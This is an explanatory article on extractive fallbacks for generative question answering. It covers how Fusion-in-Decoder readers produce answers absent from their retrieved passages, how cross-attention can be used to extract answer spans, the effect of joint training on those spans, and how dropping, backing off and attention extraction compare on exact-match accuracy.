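# Extractive fallbacks for generative question answering: dropping, backing off and extracting spans by attention

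## Why do generative models give answers that are not in their sources?

Open-domain question answering means answering a question from a large body of text, such as Wikipedia, without being told which page holds the answer. Many systems use a generative language model to write the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model can produce an answer that appears in none of the pages the system found. This answer may be a harmless rewording, an invention or an outdated fact, and a person who sees only the answer cannot easily tell which. An extractive fallback replaces an answer that does not appear in the pages with words copied from them.

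### Retrieving and reading

*Retrieving and Reading* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) traces question answering back to Baseball, a 1961 program that answered questions about American baseball games from a well-defined dictionary of facts. In 1999 the Text REtrieval Conference, an evaluation campaign for search technology, set an open-domain version of the task, in which systems searched a collection of news articles for five snippets likely to contain the answer. From 2002 the organisers required the exact short answer. Systems of that period analysed the question, searched for documents and extracted an answer, often by matching patterns. Most neural systems instead combine a retriever, which searches the collection for relevant passages, with a reader, which takes the question and those passages and returns an answer.

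A fallback acts only on the reader, after the retriever has finished its search. If the retriever missed the right page, copying from the pages it did find will not recover the answer.

An extractive reader can only return a span, an unbroken stretch of text from a passage. It typically scores each token as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, then returns the span with the best scores. A generative reader writes its answer one token at a time and can choose any token in its vocabulary at each step. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that the resulting string "might not be contained in the retrieved passages".

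Suppose a retriever is given the question "When was Barack Obama born?" and finds a passage with the sentence "Barack Obama was born on August 4, 1961, in Honolulu." A successful extractive reader copies "August 4, 1961" from the passage. A generative reader may write the same thing. It may also write a string that does not appear in the passage, such as "4 August 1961", which is correct, or "August 14, 1961", which is wrong, and nothing in its design distinguishes the two.

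Despite this, generative readers became popular because they scored better. In *FiE*, Kedia, Zaidi and Lee (2022) attribute the higher scores largely to the decoder, the half of the network that writes the answer, because it can combine information from many passages. They add that the output "often suffers from hallucinations".

The design behind most of the results on extractive fallbacks is Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which comes from Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. FiD joins the question to each passage and its title, and an encoder turns each of these inputs into a sequence of vectors, separately from the rest. The decoder then attends to all the vectors together while it writes. If E is the encoder, D the decoder and p₁ to p_N the passages, each already joined to the question, the answer is

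a = D([E(p₁); E(p₂); … ; E(p_N)]),

where the semicolons stand for laying the sequences end to end. Separate encoding keeps the computation affordable, because an encoder compares every token with every other token of the same input. A hundred passages of 250 tokens would take 625 million comparisons per layer if the encoder processed them as one text, and 6.25 million if it processes them one by one. That allowed Izacard and Grave to use far more passages than earlier readers could. Going from 10 passages to 100 improved accuracy by 3.5% on one test set and 6% on another, whereas most extractive readers peaked at around 10 to 20.

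### Questions and scores

Research on fallbacks often uses those two test sets. Natural Questions contains queries that people entered into Google Search, and its open-domain version keeps only answers of at most five tokens. TriviaQA contains questions from trivia and quiz-league websites.

The usual score is exact match (EM), the percentage of questions for which the reader's answer matches any of the accepted answers. Before comparing answers, the scoring program converts them to lower case and removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces.

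Exact match (EM) is easy to compute and unambiguous, but it rejects correct answers written in a different form. If the only accepted answer to the Obama question is "August 4, 1961", then "4 August 1961" scores zero, though a human marker would accept it. Token-level F1 gives credit for shared words. It combines precision (P), the share of predicted tokens that occur in the accepted answer, with recall (R), the share of the accepted answer's tokens that occur in the prediction, as 2PR/(P + R). The answer "August 1961" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.8 and an EM of zero. "4 August 1961" gets an F1 of 1.0, because F1 ignores word order. However, researchers mostly report EM for open-domain questions, so a fallback's drawbacks show up in the stricter score.

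### How often it happens

An out-of-context answer is a generated answer that is not a span of any retrieved passage. Xu, Liang and colleagues counted such answers in *Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering* (2021). They used a FiD reader built on BART-large, a pretrained network with 406 million parameters, and gave it 100 passages per question. On the Natural Questions test set, 6.2% of its answers were out of context, or about 224 of 3,610. On TriviaQA the rate was 11.2%, or about 1,270 of 11,313.

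The paper counts all of these as hallucinations, but comparing strings can't justify so strong a word, since it would also count "4 August 1961". This may partly explain the higher rate on TriviaQA. The 2021 experiments follow the settings of Izacard and Grave, who trained their TriviaQA reader on answers supplied by the people who wrote the questions, and their wording may differ from Wikipedia's.

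These figures are from 2021, for a small model that returned a few words at a time. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examines a current system, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The study used a language model to split 7,491 summaries from March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and to check each claim against the text of the pages that the summary cited. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 4.1% of all claims, the pages contradicted the claim or disagreed with one another about it, and for another 7.0% they did not address it.

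The 11.0% and 11.2% figures measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that nothing has changed in five years. The 2026 figure is a share of claims, and a summary contains about 13 of them, so the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim is probably a good deal higher than 11%. The 2026 test also accepts a reworded claim if a cited page supports it, while the 2021 test rejects any rewording. Claims in the 2026 test are checked only against the cited pages, rather than against everything the retriever found, as in 2021.

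### What pulls an answer away from the passages

In a generative reader the passages influence the answer without limiting it, and ordinary training does not add the missing limit. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log P(aₖ | question, passages, a₁ … aₖ₋₁),

where aₖ is the k-th token of the accepted answer. The loss falls as the accepted answer becomes more probable. It has no term for where the words come from. If the retriever has missed the right page, training still pushes the model towards the accepted answer, and the model can then get there only by inference from other text or from parametric knowledge, which is what a model remembers from training as opposed to what it reads in the passages.

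Language models can answer many questions from knowledge stored in their parameters. Izacard and Grave cite an 11-billion-parameter version of the T5 language model that reached an EM of 36.6 on Natural Questions without any passages. This knowledge can help on questions where a reader that sticks to the passages cannot score, because none of the 100 passages contains an accepted answer. This was the case for 374 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions and 1,347 questions in TriviaQA.

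But out-of-context answers also occur when the right words are there to copy. Xu, Liang and colleagues print four examples from Natural Questions, and in each of them the passage contained a suitable answer:

| The model wrote | The passage had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "unhealthy people" | "overweight people" | a related word with a different meaning |
| "guitar-electric transmission" | "turbo-electric transmission" | a nonsensical compound |
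| a misspelling of "Shaq Thompson" | "Shaq Thompson" | a garbled name |
| "639" | "645" | an outdated figure from the training data |

"Unhealthy people" is the hardest of these errors to catch, because it sounds like a sensible answer and readers can only tell it is wrong by comparing it with the passage. "Guitar-electric" is obviously wrong even without the passage. The decoder got "electric" right but filled the other half of the compound with "guitar", perhaps because the two words often appear together. For the misspelt name, the paper suggests that the model may have been starting to write "Shaquille". Both errors arise partly because the decoder chooses one token at a time, so one bad choice spoils a string that copying would have kept intact.

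The origin of the answer "639" is clearer. The question was "how many cracker barrels in the united states", which refers to a restaurant chain. The same question appears in the training set with the answer 639, which came from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia. The retrieved passage, from a 2018 copy, gave 645. So the model wrote the figure it had memorised even though the newer one was in its input.

In all four cases, the decoder's cross-attention (the weights it gives each input token as it writes) was concentrated on words in the passage. The attention-based fallback builds on this observation. Four hand-picked examples cannot show how common each kind of error is, or how often attention falls on the right words when the generated answer is wrong.

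Models released since 2021 still give outdated answers. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) questioned models with web search about facts that had changed after their training, such as which club a footballer plays for. When the researchers held the search results constant, between 1.0% and 9.4% of answers, depending on the model, cited a page that contradicted them. Outdated answers accounted for much of this. On open questions that included a request for a source, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 up-to-date ones.

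The same researchers also estimated how strongly each layer of the network favoured the old club and the new one. When qwen3-8b, a small model, failed, the new club was ahead early in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. The page evidently had some effect, but not enough to change the answer. The prompts restated the old club as a fact, so the model's memory was not the only thing favouring it.

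For models that follow instructions, part of the remedy can be as simple as asking them to answer only from the source. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave claude-haiku-4-5, a small model from Anthropic, reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. The model made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material left out. When it was asked to answer only from the material and to say where the material fell short, the rate was zero. This was a pilot with 30 cases in which the tested model also served as judge, but a stronger judge found a similar contrast, with rates of 85% and 2%. The errors that remained with the instruction were mostly overstatements. For example, the model turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no", an error similar to "unhealthy people".

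Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue on similar grounds in *HalluHard* that tests of whether a model keeps to its context also measure whether it follows instructions. This problem doesn't arise for a FiD reader, which takes a question and a passage as input and was never trained to follow an instruction to stay within the text. Keeping it to the passages requires different training, a restriction on what it may write, or a check on the finished answer.

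Xu, Liang and colleagues compare four ways of treating the finished answer:

- Keeping everything: return what the model generates, whether or not it appears in a passage.
- Dropping: replace an out-of-context answer with an empty string.
- Backing off: replace an out-of-context answer with the span to which cross-attention points, and keep all other generated answers.
- Attention extraction: return the span to which cross-attention points for every question, even when the generated answer was already in the passages.

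## How does attention inside a generative model point to an answer span?

Backing off and attention extraction both need a span to return. Xu and colleagues find this span using the cross-attention weights that the decoder already computes when generating an answer, so they need no second model or extra parameters. They assume that when the decoder generates a word of the answer, it attends most strongly to where that word appears in the passages.

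### From attention weights to positions

Cross-attention is the step in which the decoder draws on the encoder's output. Suppose the encoder has turned the n input tokens into n vectors, the rows of a matrix X, and the decoder's state as it prepares to write a token is the vector h. Three learned matrices produce a query from the state, and a key and a value from each input token:

q = hW₁, K = XW₂, V = XW₃.

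The dot product of the query with the key of token i gives a similarity score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

sᵢ = q · Kᵢ, αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The decoder uses them to mix the values into a single vector, (Σᵢ αᵢVᵢ)W₄, which it combines with its own state. In FiD, the n tokens come from all 100 passages, so the total weight of 1 is divided among the tokens of every passage. A high weight therefore identifies both a passage and a position within it.

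A decoder computes many sets of these weights for every token it writes. BART-large has 12 decoder layers, each with 16 heads, which are parallel copies of the calculation with their own learned matrices. Xu and colleagues use only the last layer and average the weights over its heads. If the generated answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₜ, then

P(start = i) = the averaged weight on input token i while the decoder writes y₁,

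P(end = i) = the averaged weight on input token i while the decoder writes yₜ.

The tokens in the middle of the answer are not used directly to locate the span, and the generated tokens don't have to match those in the passage. In one example from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a single paragraph, the decoder generates "Stanford University" as three tokens, "Stan", "ford" and "University", while the paragraph has two, "Stanford" and "University". The first generated token attends to "Stanford" and the last to "University", which is enough to mark the span.

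### Choosing the span

Two sets of probabilities do not yet make a span, because the likeliest start may come after the likeliest end or lie in a different passage. Xu and colleagues therefore set a maximum length and form two candidates:

1. Take the likeliest start, then the likeliest end that follows it within the maximum length.
2. Take the likeliest end, then the likeliest start that precedes it within the maximum length.

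They return the candidate with the higher probability. A span's score is usually the product of its start and end probabilities, as in the extractive reader of *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020).

For an invented example, take the question "Who ran the library before Ana Ruiz?" and a passage of seven tokens, "Ana Ruiz succeeded Tom Hale in 2015". The decoder has written "Thomas Hale", which is not in the passage. Its attention while writing "Thomas" gives the start probabilities, and its attention while writing "Hale" gives the end probabilities:

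| | Ana | Ruiz | succeeded | Tom | Hale | in | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| End | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose a span can be at most three tokens long. The most likely start is "Ana", and the most likely end within that limit is "Ruiz", so the first candidate is "Ana Ruiz", which scores 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. The most likely end is "Hale", and the most likely start within the limit is "Tom", so the second candidate is "Tom Hale", which scores 0.35 × 0.55 ≈ 0.19. The method returns "Tom Hale", which is correct. If it had worked only from the most likely start, it would have returned the wrong person.

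Without the length limit, both routes would lead to "Ana Ruiz succeeded Tom Hale", because its score of 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 is higher than that of either short span.

Considering only two candidates is quick, but it can miss the best span. Suppose the most likely start, at 0.4, is in a passage where no nearby end exceeds 0.02, and the most likely end, also at 0.4, is in another passage where no nearby start exceeds 0.02. Each candidate then scores at most 0.008. A span in a third passage with a start and an end of 0.3 each would score 0.09, but the method would never consider it. Attention sometimes spreads over several passages. For the question "what was the city of beijing previously known as", Xu and colleagues show it divided among "Beiping", "Peking" and "Ji", though with a large part on the most likely answer.

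The method returns a span even when the passages contain no answer, because the attention weights must add up to 1. The paper notes that attention may then concentrate on the most plausible candidate. A span's score is a product of attention weights, not the probability that the decoder would write those words, so the span with the most attention can differ from the one the model is most likely to generate.

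### Pointer networks

Reading an answer off attention goes back to *Pointer Networks*, by Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015). They worked on geometric problems such as finding a convex hull, the smallest convex polygon that encloses a set of points. The answer is a list of some of the input points, so a decoder with a fixed vocabulary is a poor fit when the number of points varies.

With 50 points, a network without attention found the right polygon 1.9% of the time, and adding ordinary attention raised this to 38.9%. The researchers saw that the attention was already "pointing" at the correct input points, so they removed the step that mixes the inputs into one vector and used the attention weights themselves as the output, which raised accuracy to 72.6%.

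Reading comprehension models soon adopted this approach. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016) describes a model that uses attention to select a word directly from the document. Its example is a text in which people observed a UFO "in January and again in March" and a question about the month of a sighting. If attention falls equally on both months, a mixture of their vectors may not correspond to either one, whereas selecting by attention always yields a word from the text. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016) applied a pointer network to SQuAD. Its better version, which predicted only the answer's start and end, reached an EM of 67.6%.

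Xu and colleagues cite pointer networks as an inspiration, but their basic method uses ordinary attention, which is trained differently. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) explains that attention and pointer networks have almost the same implementation, but a pointer network learns from a label that gives the correct position at each step. Ordinary attention has no such label. It is an intermediate quantity that training adjusts only to help the decoder predict the next word, so if it falls on the answer's position, that is a side effect.

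### Joint training

Joint training adds the missing labels. If the accepted answer begins at position b and ends at position e in the passages, the span loss is

S = −log P(start = b) − log P(end = e).

It is small when attention is concentrated on the right two tokens. In the library example, where the right span is "Tom Hale", S = −ln 0.35 − ln 0.55 ≈ 1.65. If training raised the two weights to 0.80 and 0.90, S would fall to about 0.33. The complete loss combines S with the ordinary generative loss G, the negative log-probability of the accepted answer:

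L = (1 − λ)G + λS.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, training is ordinary, and larger values put more emphasis on pointing to the answer span. Xu and colleagues chose λ by validation. The network doesn't change, so the same model can still both generate and extract.

*Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (2019) set a close precedent in machine translation by supervising the decoder's cross-attention with word alignments, which match each translated word to its source word.

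The span loss still doesn't directly train the decoder for the situation in which a fallback is used. During training, the decoder receives the earlier tokens of the accepted answer, regardless of what it would have written itself, so S trains it where to attend while it processes a correct answer. A fallback uses the attention when the decoder has just written something that isn't in the passages. In the library example, the end probabilities depend on the decoder having begun with "Thomas", a token that may not have appeared in the training answer.

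#### Where the labels come from

The span loss needs positions, but the training data for open-domain question answering supply only answer strings. Xu and colleagues fill the gap with distant supervision, which means that a rule produces the labels instead of a person. The rule searches the passages for the accepted answer. With 100 passages it may find many copies, and the paper compares three ways of dealing with them:

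- Label all occurrences as correct.
- Label only the first occurrence, on the assumption that the retriever ranks the more relevant passages higher.
- Label only the occurrence that the model's current attention makes most likely.

They tested these labelling options with the smaller BART-base model on the Natural Questions development set. Labelling the first occurrence worked best, and labelling the most likely one was slightly worse. Labelling all occurrences was clearly worst for both generated and extracted answers, and results fell below those of ordinary training as λ grew.

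Labelling every string that matches the answer produces false labels, because the matching text often does not answer the question. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, give the example of a question about where Ada Lovelace was born. The answer is London, but "London" also appears in the sentence "Ada Lovelace died in 1852 in London". Labelling every copy trains attention to find the string regardless of what the sentence is about. This problem is probably worst for short and common answers, such as years.

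Under the usual form of such a loss, an answer that appears 20 times would ideally receive 5% of the start weight at each occurrence. Spreading the weight this way would do little harm to extraction, since every copy yields the same words. It is more harmful for generation, because the weights also control what reaches the decoder. The decoder then receives a mixture of all 20 sentences, including the irrelevant ones.

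This result doesn't rule out learning from several occurrences at once. The reader in *Dense Passage Retrieval* also counts every correct span in a relevant passage, but it sums their probabilities before taking the logarithm, so the model can reach a low loss by giving high probability to just one of them. Other evidence does favour committing to a single span. In *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, Min, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained on the solution to which the model currently assigned the highest probability. They improved on earlier methods by 2 to 10 percentage points across six tasks, which they attribute mainly to not summing over all solutions.

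Xu and colleagues found that using the first occurrence worked slightly better still, but their passages were unusually well ordered. The passages came from the system of Izacard and Grave, who had trained their retriever to imitate a FiD reader's attention. With a weaker retriever, the first occurrence would more often be a chance match, and Xu and colleagues recommend using the most likely span in that case.

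### How well the spans score

The table gives Xu and colleagues' EM scores for generated and attention-extracted answers. "Joint" marks the models with joint training. The open-domain scores cover the full test sets, including questions for which no passage contains an accepted answer.

| Model | SQuAD, generated | SQuAD, extracted | Natural Questions, generated | Natural Questions, extracted | TriviaQA, generated | TriviaQA, extracted |
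|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 79.96 | 79.99 | 48.03 | 41.63 | 67.79 | 58.31 |
| BART-base, joint | 79.82 | 81.13 | 49.09 | 46.18 | 68.16 | 63.72 |
| BART-large | 84.23 | 62.94 | 52.58 | 35.15 | 70.64 | 40.46 |
| BART-large, joint | 84.17 | 85.53 | 53.43 | 50.03 | 71.15 | 67.21 |

The most surprising result is in the first row. BART-base was not trained to point to answer spans, yet on SQuAD the spans taken from its attention scored as well as the answers it generated. Attention evidently learns to locate answers as a by-product of generating them, at least when a small model reads a single paragraph. When the same model read 100 passages, extracting answers instead of generating them lowered its score by 6.4 points on Natural Questions and 9.5 on TriviaQA.

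Joint training helped BART-large much more, raising the scores of its extracted answers by 22.6 points on SQuAD, 14.9 on Natural Questions and 26.8 on TriviaQA. Extraction then did slightly better than generation on SQuAD, where every accepted answer is a span of the paragraph. It remained 3.4 and 3.9 points behind on the open-domain sets. It still beat the best earlier extractive scores in the paper's comparison, which were 48.2 on Natural Questions from the larger version of the ColBERT system and 63.2 on TriviaQA from the smaller one.

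Training the attention to point to answer spans did almost no harm to the generated answers. Their scores changed by less than 0.1 points on SQuAD and improved by about 0.9 and 0.5 points on the other two datasets with BART-large. These gains are small enough that they could be partly chance.

These scores measure extraction on every question. Backing off uses the extracted span only for out-of-context answers, so its accuracy depends on how well attention locates the answer in a small, unusual subset of questions.

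### Why the larger model pointed worse

Before joint training, BART-large generated better answers than BART-base on all three datasets, but its attention pointed to worse answer spans. The gap on TriviaQA was almost 18 points. Something similar happened on SQuAD, where the model reads only one paragraph, so competition among 100 passages can't fully explain the result.

The attention was often in the wrong place altogether, and most of the errors were more than a slip of a word or two at the edges of the right span. Token-level F1, which gives credit for partial overlap, fell from 88.07 with BART-base to 73.82 with BART-large on SQuAD, nearly as much as EM did.

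Xu and colleagues hypothesize, but don't test, that BART-large relies less on the alignment between cross-attention and the answer because it is deeper and has more capacity. This is plausible because every decoder layer can bring in information from the passages, so a deep decoder may have identified the answer well before its last layer, leaving that layer's attention free for something else. But the comparison involves only two models, which differ in width as well as depth.

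In *Optimizing Retrieval-augmented Reader Models via Token Elimination*, Berchansky, Izsak and colleagues (2023) gave a FiD reader 100 passages, one of which was known to be relevant, for each of 1,000 questions that call for long answers. At each decoder layer, they selected the 10% of input tokens that received the most attention and counted how many came from the relevant passage. The share was highest in the second and third of the 12 layers. The study used a different pretrained model and looked at whole passages rather than exact spans, but it gives little reason to expect attention in the last layer to be the best guide to the answer's location.

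Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of the pattern in speech recognition and translation, in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*. They compared attention with a separate measure of how much each part of the input mattered to the output. For English speech recognition with a 12-layer decoder, the correlation between the two peaked at 0.611 in the ninth layer and was 0.561 in the last.

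A different explanation is that the decoder can rely on the words it has already written. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, studied a German-to-English translation model. When it could predict the next word largely from its own output, as with "gentlemen" after "ladies and", its attention tended to settle on the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop. These tokens had value vectors close to zero, so attending to them took in almost nothing from the source. The same happened with the last pieces of words that the tokeniser had split. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà masked the weights on these closing tokens, the alignment error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3%, because the remaining attention was still partly on the right words.

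If BART behaves like this, the end of an extracted span is especially prone to error. After a decoder has written "Shaq Thomp", it can finish the name with little help from the passage, yet its attention at that step determines where the span ends. A larger model predicts continuations better, so it might attend to the passage less often.

Averaging over heads may also obscure the signal from the useful ones. *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (Yeh, Meng and Tang, 2025) used attention in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to work out when each word in a recording ends. Whisper's medium version has 384 cross-attention heads. Most heads were useless for this task, and in 72% of recordings from one dataset, the most accurate head was one of the same 20. With a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, the best head for each recording reached an F1 of 76.0, compared with 64.0 for an average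 over the upper half of the layers. This comparison favours the single head because the researchers used the correct timings to pick it. Without those timings, an average may be the safer choice, and Papi and colleagues found that averaging usually beat individual heads.

Scoring the spans extracted by each layer and head of BART-large before joint training would help to separate these explanations, but Xu and colleagues report only the averaged last layer. Their results do show that a large model can point to answers with that layer's averaged attention, since joint training made BART-large the better pointer on every dataset. An operator can't assume that a stronger generator has a more reliable fallback unless someone has trained or tested its attention for this purpose.

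### Ranking passages by attention

The same weights can also rank passages. Izacard and Grave had already found that a FiD reader attends more to useful passages. EM fell from 48.2 to 42.9 when they cut the reader's input from 100 passages to the retriever's top 10, but only to 46.8 when they kept the 10 passages with the most attention. They scored each passage by averaging the pre-softmax attention scores over all layers, all heads and all tokens in the passage, and got the best results using only the attention for the first output token. *Scaling Down, LiTting Up* (2023) later used the same kind of score to reorder search results.

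Xu and colleagues instead multiply a passage's total start probability by its total end probability:

score(p) = Σ P(start = i) × Σ P(end = i),

where both sums run over the tokens of passage p and the question joined to it. A passage that receives 60% of the start attention and 50% of the end attention scores 0.30.

The resulting passage order had higher precision at 1 than the order from Izacard and Grave's retriever. Precision at 1 is the percentage of questions for which the top-ranked passage contains an accepted answer. On Natural Questions, it rose from 50.36 to 62.69 with the jointly trained BART-base and to 66.59 with BART-large. On TriviaQA, it rose from 55.43 to 67.44 with BART-large.

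These gains are large, but the comparison favours the reader. A retriever has to search millions of passages, so it encodes questions and passages separately and compares the encodings, whereas the reader processes each passage together with the question. The test also counts any passage containing the answer string as relevant, including ones like the sentence about Ada Lovelace's death, and joint training rewards attention to answer strings. The paper gives no ranking results for models without joint training, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from joint training and how much from using a reader.

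### Do attention weights show what a model used?

Using attention in this way touches on a long-running dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Researchers often displayed the weights as coloured highlights over a text to explain why a model gave its answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that this was unjustified. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

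They tested both expectations on recurrent networks, an older kind of model, for classification, question answering and inference tasks. Attention agreed only weakly with a gradient-based measure of importance. On questions about CNN news articles, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They could also often construct very different attention weights that left the output unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended to the word "waste", but moving the attention to other words, such as "was", gave practically the same prediction.

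Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no actual model had produced these substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so the fact that other weights would have worked doesn't make the real ones arbitrary. In their view, attention provides an explanation, but not necessarily the only one.

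They also trained alternative models to produce misleading weights, then tested those weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 of 0.905 and the misleading ones 0.700, so the original weights did carry information about which words matter. They also noted that shuffling the weights had disturbed the CNN question-answering task much less than the classification tasks. This matters for extraction because finding one name in a long article restricts where a model can attend more than deciding whether a review is positive does.

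*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that a token's influence in a transformer depends on the size of its value vector as well as its attention weight. In the translation study, end-of-sentence markers had high weights but contributed almost nothing. Papi and colleagues estimate that cross-attention in their speech models accounts for only about half of the input's relevance.

The question is still contested, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that raw attention weights are not enough evidence of what causes an output, and recommends removing parts of the network and observing what changes.

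An extractive fallback can largely avoid this dispute because it only needs attention to point to the right words. We can test that directly by comparing the extracted span, such as "Tom Hale", with the accepted answers, whether or not the weights caused the model's answer. Yeh and colleagues use attention in the same limited way. They check its timings against known word boundaries, without having to explain why Whisper wrote a particular word.

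Attention must also point to the right place, which is a separate requirement and not always an easier one. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention in their translation model explained its predictions well in the very cases where it failed to locate the matching word, because attention on the full stop showed that the model was relying on its own earlier output. BART-large before joint training shows that a good generator's attention can also fail to locate the answer. Joint training makes attention a prediction with a correct answer, as in a pointer network, and its scores are then good enough to make it a serious candidate for a fallback.

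For the answer "guitar-electric transmission", attention was a good guide to the correct words in the passage but not to where "guitar" came from. Xu and colleagues also suggest showing users the reranked passages beside a generated answer to make the system easier to interpret. Those passages may help a user check the answer, but attention alone doesn't establish that the model took its answer from them.

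## How much exact-match accuracy does each strategy cost?

Xu and colleagues compared the four strategies on the answerable subset, the test questions for which at least one retrieved passage contains an accepted answer. It includes 3,236 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions and 9,966 of the 11,313 in TriviaQA.

The table gives the results for their best reader, BART-large with joint training. The counts are calculated from the published percentages. An answer is "right" if it is an exact match (EM).

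| Strategy | Natural Questions, EM | Right answers (of 3,236) | TriviaQA, EM | Right answers (of 9,966) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping everything | 59.18 | 1,915 | 80.03 | 7,976 |
| Attention extraction | 55.72 | 1,803 | 76.10 | 7,584 |
| Dropping | 58.87 | 1,905 | 76.60 | 7,634 |
| Backing off | 59.55 | 1,927 | 80.52 | 8,025 |

Backing off scored highest on both datasets, but only 0.37 and 0.49 points above plain generation. Extracting every answer lowered exact-match accuracy by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 3.9 on TriviaQA. Dropping lowered it by 0.31 points on Natural Questions and 3.43 on TriviaQA, where it did barely better than extracting every answer.

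### Counting gains and losses

The strategies start from the same generated answers, so each difference between their scores comes from an identifiable group of questions. Let N be the number of questions and K the number of right answers that are in the passages. Let D be the number of right answers that are out of context, and R the number of right spans among the replacements. Then

keeping everything = (K + D)/N,

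dropping = K/N,

backing off = (K + R)/N.

K appears in all three because dropping and backing off don't touch an answer that is in the passages. Subtracting one line from another gives

keeping everything − dropping = D/N,

backing off − dropping = R/N,

backing off − keeping everything = (R − D)/N.

Dropping therefore lowers EM by the share of questions whose discarded answer was right. Backing off improves on dropping by R, the share whose replacement is right. R can't be negative, because EM scores an empty string and a wrong answer both as zero, so backing off can never have a lower EM than dropping.

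On Natural Questions, backing off discarded 10 right answers (D = 1,915 − 1,905) and added 22 right replacements (R = 1,927 − 1,905), for a net gain of 12. On TriviaQA, D is 342 and R is 391, for a net gain of 49, so most of the right replacements only made up for right answers the strategy had discarded.

An out-of-context answer can be right even when the passages contain an accepted answer, because a question can have several accepted answers, and TriviaQA's lists include many aliases. If the passages have "John F. Kennedy" and the reader outputs "JFK", the answer can be both right and out of context. The replacement may be right too, in which case the question counts towards both D and R.

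Differences in capitalization could add to the total. Izacard and Grave convert TriviaQA answers written entirely in capitals to title case before training, so a reader trained this way may learn to write "Nasa" where a passage has "NASA". EM is case-insensitive, but a case-sensitive search of the passages would not find the answer.

The same counting explains why attention extraction scored lowest. It returns the same spans as backing off for out-of-context answers, so the two strategies differ only where the generated answer was already in the passages. Attention extraction replaces those answers, which backing off keeps, and it got 124 fewer questions right on Natural Questions and 441 fewer on TriviaQA as a result.

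For these questions, extracting spans by attention gave about 94% as many correct answers as generation did on each dataset. It found 1,781 correct spans on Natural Questions, compared with 1,905 correct generated answers, and 7,193 on TriviaQA, compared with 7,634.

Kedia and colleagues found that earlier extractive readers trailed a generative FiD reader by an average of 3.7 points on Natural Questions and 7.2 on TriviaQA. The corresponding gaps for attention extraction with joint training were 3.4 and 3.9 points on the full test sets. The comparisons use different models, but the smaller gap on TriviaQA suggests that a span from the generator's own attention can be a fairly good substitute for its answer.

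### Backing off without joint training

For BART-large without joint training, backing off lowered the score on answerable TriviaQA questions from 79.42 to 77.81, a loss of 160 correct answers. The jointly trained model gained 49 correct answers.

The difference is unsurprising, because this model's attention was a poor guide to the answer. If the model produced as many right out-of-context answers as the jointly trained one, 342, then only about 182 of its replacements were right, fewer than half as many as with joint training. This estimate is rough, because the two models may have produced different numbers of right out-of-context answers.

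Someone who adds this fallback to an existing reader without retraining it could therefore make the reader less accurate.

### Adding back the unanswerable questions

The comparison leaves out the 374 and 1,347 questions whose passages contain no accepted answer. This is reasonable for testing how well a method chooses a span, since every span is wrong on these questions. But it means the comparison misses some of the accuracy lost by restricting answers to the passages. If a generative reader gets such a question right, its answer must be out of context, so dropping and backing off discard it and cannot find a correct replacement.

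An operator doesn't know in advance which questions are answerable, so the full test set is the more realistic comparison. Xu and colleagues don't report backing off on it, but their published scores are enough for an estimate:

1. With joint training, plain generation by BART-large scored 53.43 on the full Natural Questions test set and 71.15 on TriviaQA, which is 1,929 and 8,049 right answers.
2. Of these, 1,915 and 7,976 were in the answerable subset. The remaining 14 and 73 were answers to questions that the comparison left out.
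3. Backing off gets none of the left-out questions right, so its totals stay at 1,927 and 8,025.
4. Dividing by 3,610 and 11,313 gives an EM of 53.38 on Natural Questions and 70.94 on TriviaQA.

| Strategy | Natural Questions, full test set | TriviaQA, full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping everything (published) | 53.43 | 71.15 |
| Backing off (calculated) | 53.38 | 70.94 |
| Dropping (calculated) | 52.77 | 67.48 |
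| Attention extraction (published) | 50.03 | 67.21 |

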